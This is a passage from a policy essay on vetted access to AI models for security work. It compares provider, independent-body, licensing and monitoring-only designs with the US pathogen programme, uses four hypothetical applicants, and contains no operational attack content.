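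Requiring applicants to prove their role stops an attacker from getting in by claiming to be a tester. This requirement is hardest on people without an employer. The pathogen programme is an extreme case, since people can apply only through a laboratory. A fairer rule would accept several kinds of proof, such as credit for flaws the applicant has found or a sponsor who knows the applicant's work.

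*Scope of permitted work.* Limits on scope stop an approved tester from using the model to attack a stranger's website, but overly detailed limits create a lot of paperwork. The 230 pathogen laboratories needed 960 approved amendments in 2024, about four each, and more than half of these changed the description of existing work. A bug hunter's plans change much faster, because one flaw leads to another. A broad limit would suit her better, such as one that lets her build exploits on her own machines but attack live systems only with the owner's written consent.

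*Logging and confidentiality.* A provider needs logs to spot a stolen account, but those logs also give it a collection of unpublished flaws. IAPS distinguishes between information about use, such as login times and the number of requests, and the content of the requests. A provider could monitor usage information continuously, keep the content encrypted for a short period and let staff open it only after an alert. It should also promise not to use a researcher's flaw or pass it on before the maintainer has had time to repair it. Encryption and short retention cost money and make it harder to investigate old misuse. IAPS also notes that developers have a reason to compete for customers by monitoring less. A common minimum level of monitoring would help.

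*Emergency access* keeps the approval process from delaying the response to a breach. Under the pathogen rules, firefighters and other first responders may enter a laboratory alone if staff can't escort them, and the laboratory accounts for its samples afterwards. The regulation itself, published in the eCFR, lets officials speed up a person's check for good cause. Cabinet secretaries can also exempt people who are responding to a public health emergency. The National Science and Technology Council suggested examining waivers that cover particular actions instead of particular people, with conditions set in advance and a fixed end date.

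An AI provider could adopt that last idea almost unchanged by opening malware and log analysis for 72 hours to any business customer who declares a breach, and reviewing the use afterwards. It wouldn't need to verify the breach first, because a customer who lied would get only an explanation of an attack artifact that already exists. Exploit development shouldn't open this way, since attackers would declare emergencies too. A hospital that needed an exploit could call in a firm with existing approval. In the pathogen programme, someone approved at one laboratory can work at another without a new check, and incident responders would benefit from the same arrangement. The provider's main burden would be keeping staff on call at night to override the filter when it wrongly blocks a responder.

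Approvals need an end date because people change jobs. Suppose a regime has 10,000 approved users, 2% of whom stop qualifying each year without anyone reporting it. With three-year approvals and evenly spread renewals, about 300 people at any time would hold approvals they no longer qualified for. Annual renewal would cut this to about 100 but raise the number of renewals from about 3,300 a year to 10,000. Requiring employers to report departures, as pathogen laboratories must when they end someone's access, would bring much of the same benefit with less work.

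A provider must be able to revoke a misused account's access quickly and, if it shares credentials with other providers, tell them at once. A false alarm could then lock an incident responder out of every model during a breach. The pathogen programme can suspend part of a laboratory's registration and let its other work continue. A provider could likewise withdraw exploit development first and still let the user analyse malware and logs.

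*Appeal.* An appeal corrects wrongful rejections and discourages careless ones, but it takes staff time and gives impostors a second try. People barred from handling pathogens have 180 days to appeal and remain barred in the meantime. Four appealed in 2024 and none succeeded. The first decisions may have been right, since most grounds for barring someone are matters of record, such as a conviction. OpenAI also judges whether an applicant can strengthen the security ecosystem, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Its applicants therefore need an independent appeal more than scientists seeking to handle pathogens do.

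*Published figures.* Regular figures help people notice when a regime rejects many honest applicants or misses many dishonest ones. The pathogen programme publishes annual counts of its approvals, rejections, appeals and suspensions. An AI provider could also publish its median waiting time, the share of approved users' requests that it wrongly blocks and the number of approved accounts it closes for misuse. Compiling these figures would take work, and the misuse figure would need careful interpretation, because a provider that closes no accounts may have honest users or poor monitoring.

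### Four applicants

Suppose four people want help from a leading hosted model:

- The hospital's incident responder needs to understand a malware sample tonight.
- A bug hunter who lives outside the United States and works alone has found an unpublished flaw and wants to build an exploit to show how serious it is.
- An exploit seller with a registered company and qualified staff wants a working exploit for a buyer he won't name.
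- A student on a security course wants to write an exploit for a flaw that everyone repaired years ago.

The table shows how they fare under four designs. The developer's column uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules as of late 2026. The independent body is hypothetical and accepts individuals from any country, counts past discoveries as evidence and lets universities sponsor students. The government licence copies the pathogen rules. Under the last design, everyone gets the unfiltered model with monitoring.

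| Applicant | Developer decides | Independent body | Government licence | Monitoring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital responder | Reliable help in about two days, or tonight if already approved. Wrongly delayed | Tonight with a credential, otherwise days. May be wrongly delayed | Months, unless an emergency exemption applies. Wrongly refused | Tonight. Correct, unless monitoring flags her |
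| Bug hunter abroad | Help confirming the flaw within days, but not with an exploit. Wrongly refused | Help with the exploit after a few weeks. Correct | Nothing, because she is abroad. Wrongly refused | Help at once. Correct |
| Exploit seller | Exploit help after two weeks or more, if the company accepts his evidence. May help an attacker | Exploit help after a few weeks, unless the body investigates his buyers. May help an attacker | Exploit help after months, if his record is clean. May help an attacker | Exploit help at once. May help an attacker |
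| Student | Explanations, but no exploit. Wrongly refused | Practice exploits within days, through the university. Correct | Nothing, unless the university has a licence. Wrongly refused | Help at once. Correct |

The independent body does best partly because it is only a proposal. In practice, it would have its own backlog, and its reviewers would have to judge work from countries and companies they knew little about.

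The responder could start tonight under any of these designs if reading attack artifacts needed no approval and the filter recognised what she was doing. She may also get help through a security company that already has access. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes OpenAI's plan to reach hospitals and schools through such companies, but notes that this makes them responsible for much of the oversight. An attacker who broke into one of these companies could reach many hospitals' data as well as the model.

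Refusing the student access does little immediate harm, since he can probably finish his coursework with an open-weight model. Refusing the bug hunter does more, because she may then report the flaw she found without proof that it is serious, and a busy maintainer may give it low priority.

A regime would have to control what the exploit seller does with his results, because checking his papers or his requests would not stop him. For example, it could require approved users to report every new flaw to the maintainer within 90 days and to record anyone else who receives the exploit. An independent body could withdraw his credential if he broke those rules, and a government could prosecute him for lying about his buyers. The rules would also burden honest testers, whose contracts often forbid them to tell outsiders what they found in a client's systems. An exception for flaws in a client's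 private software would solve most of that problem. The conflict would remain for flaws in products that others also use, which are the ones the seller wants.
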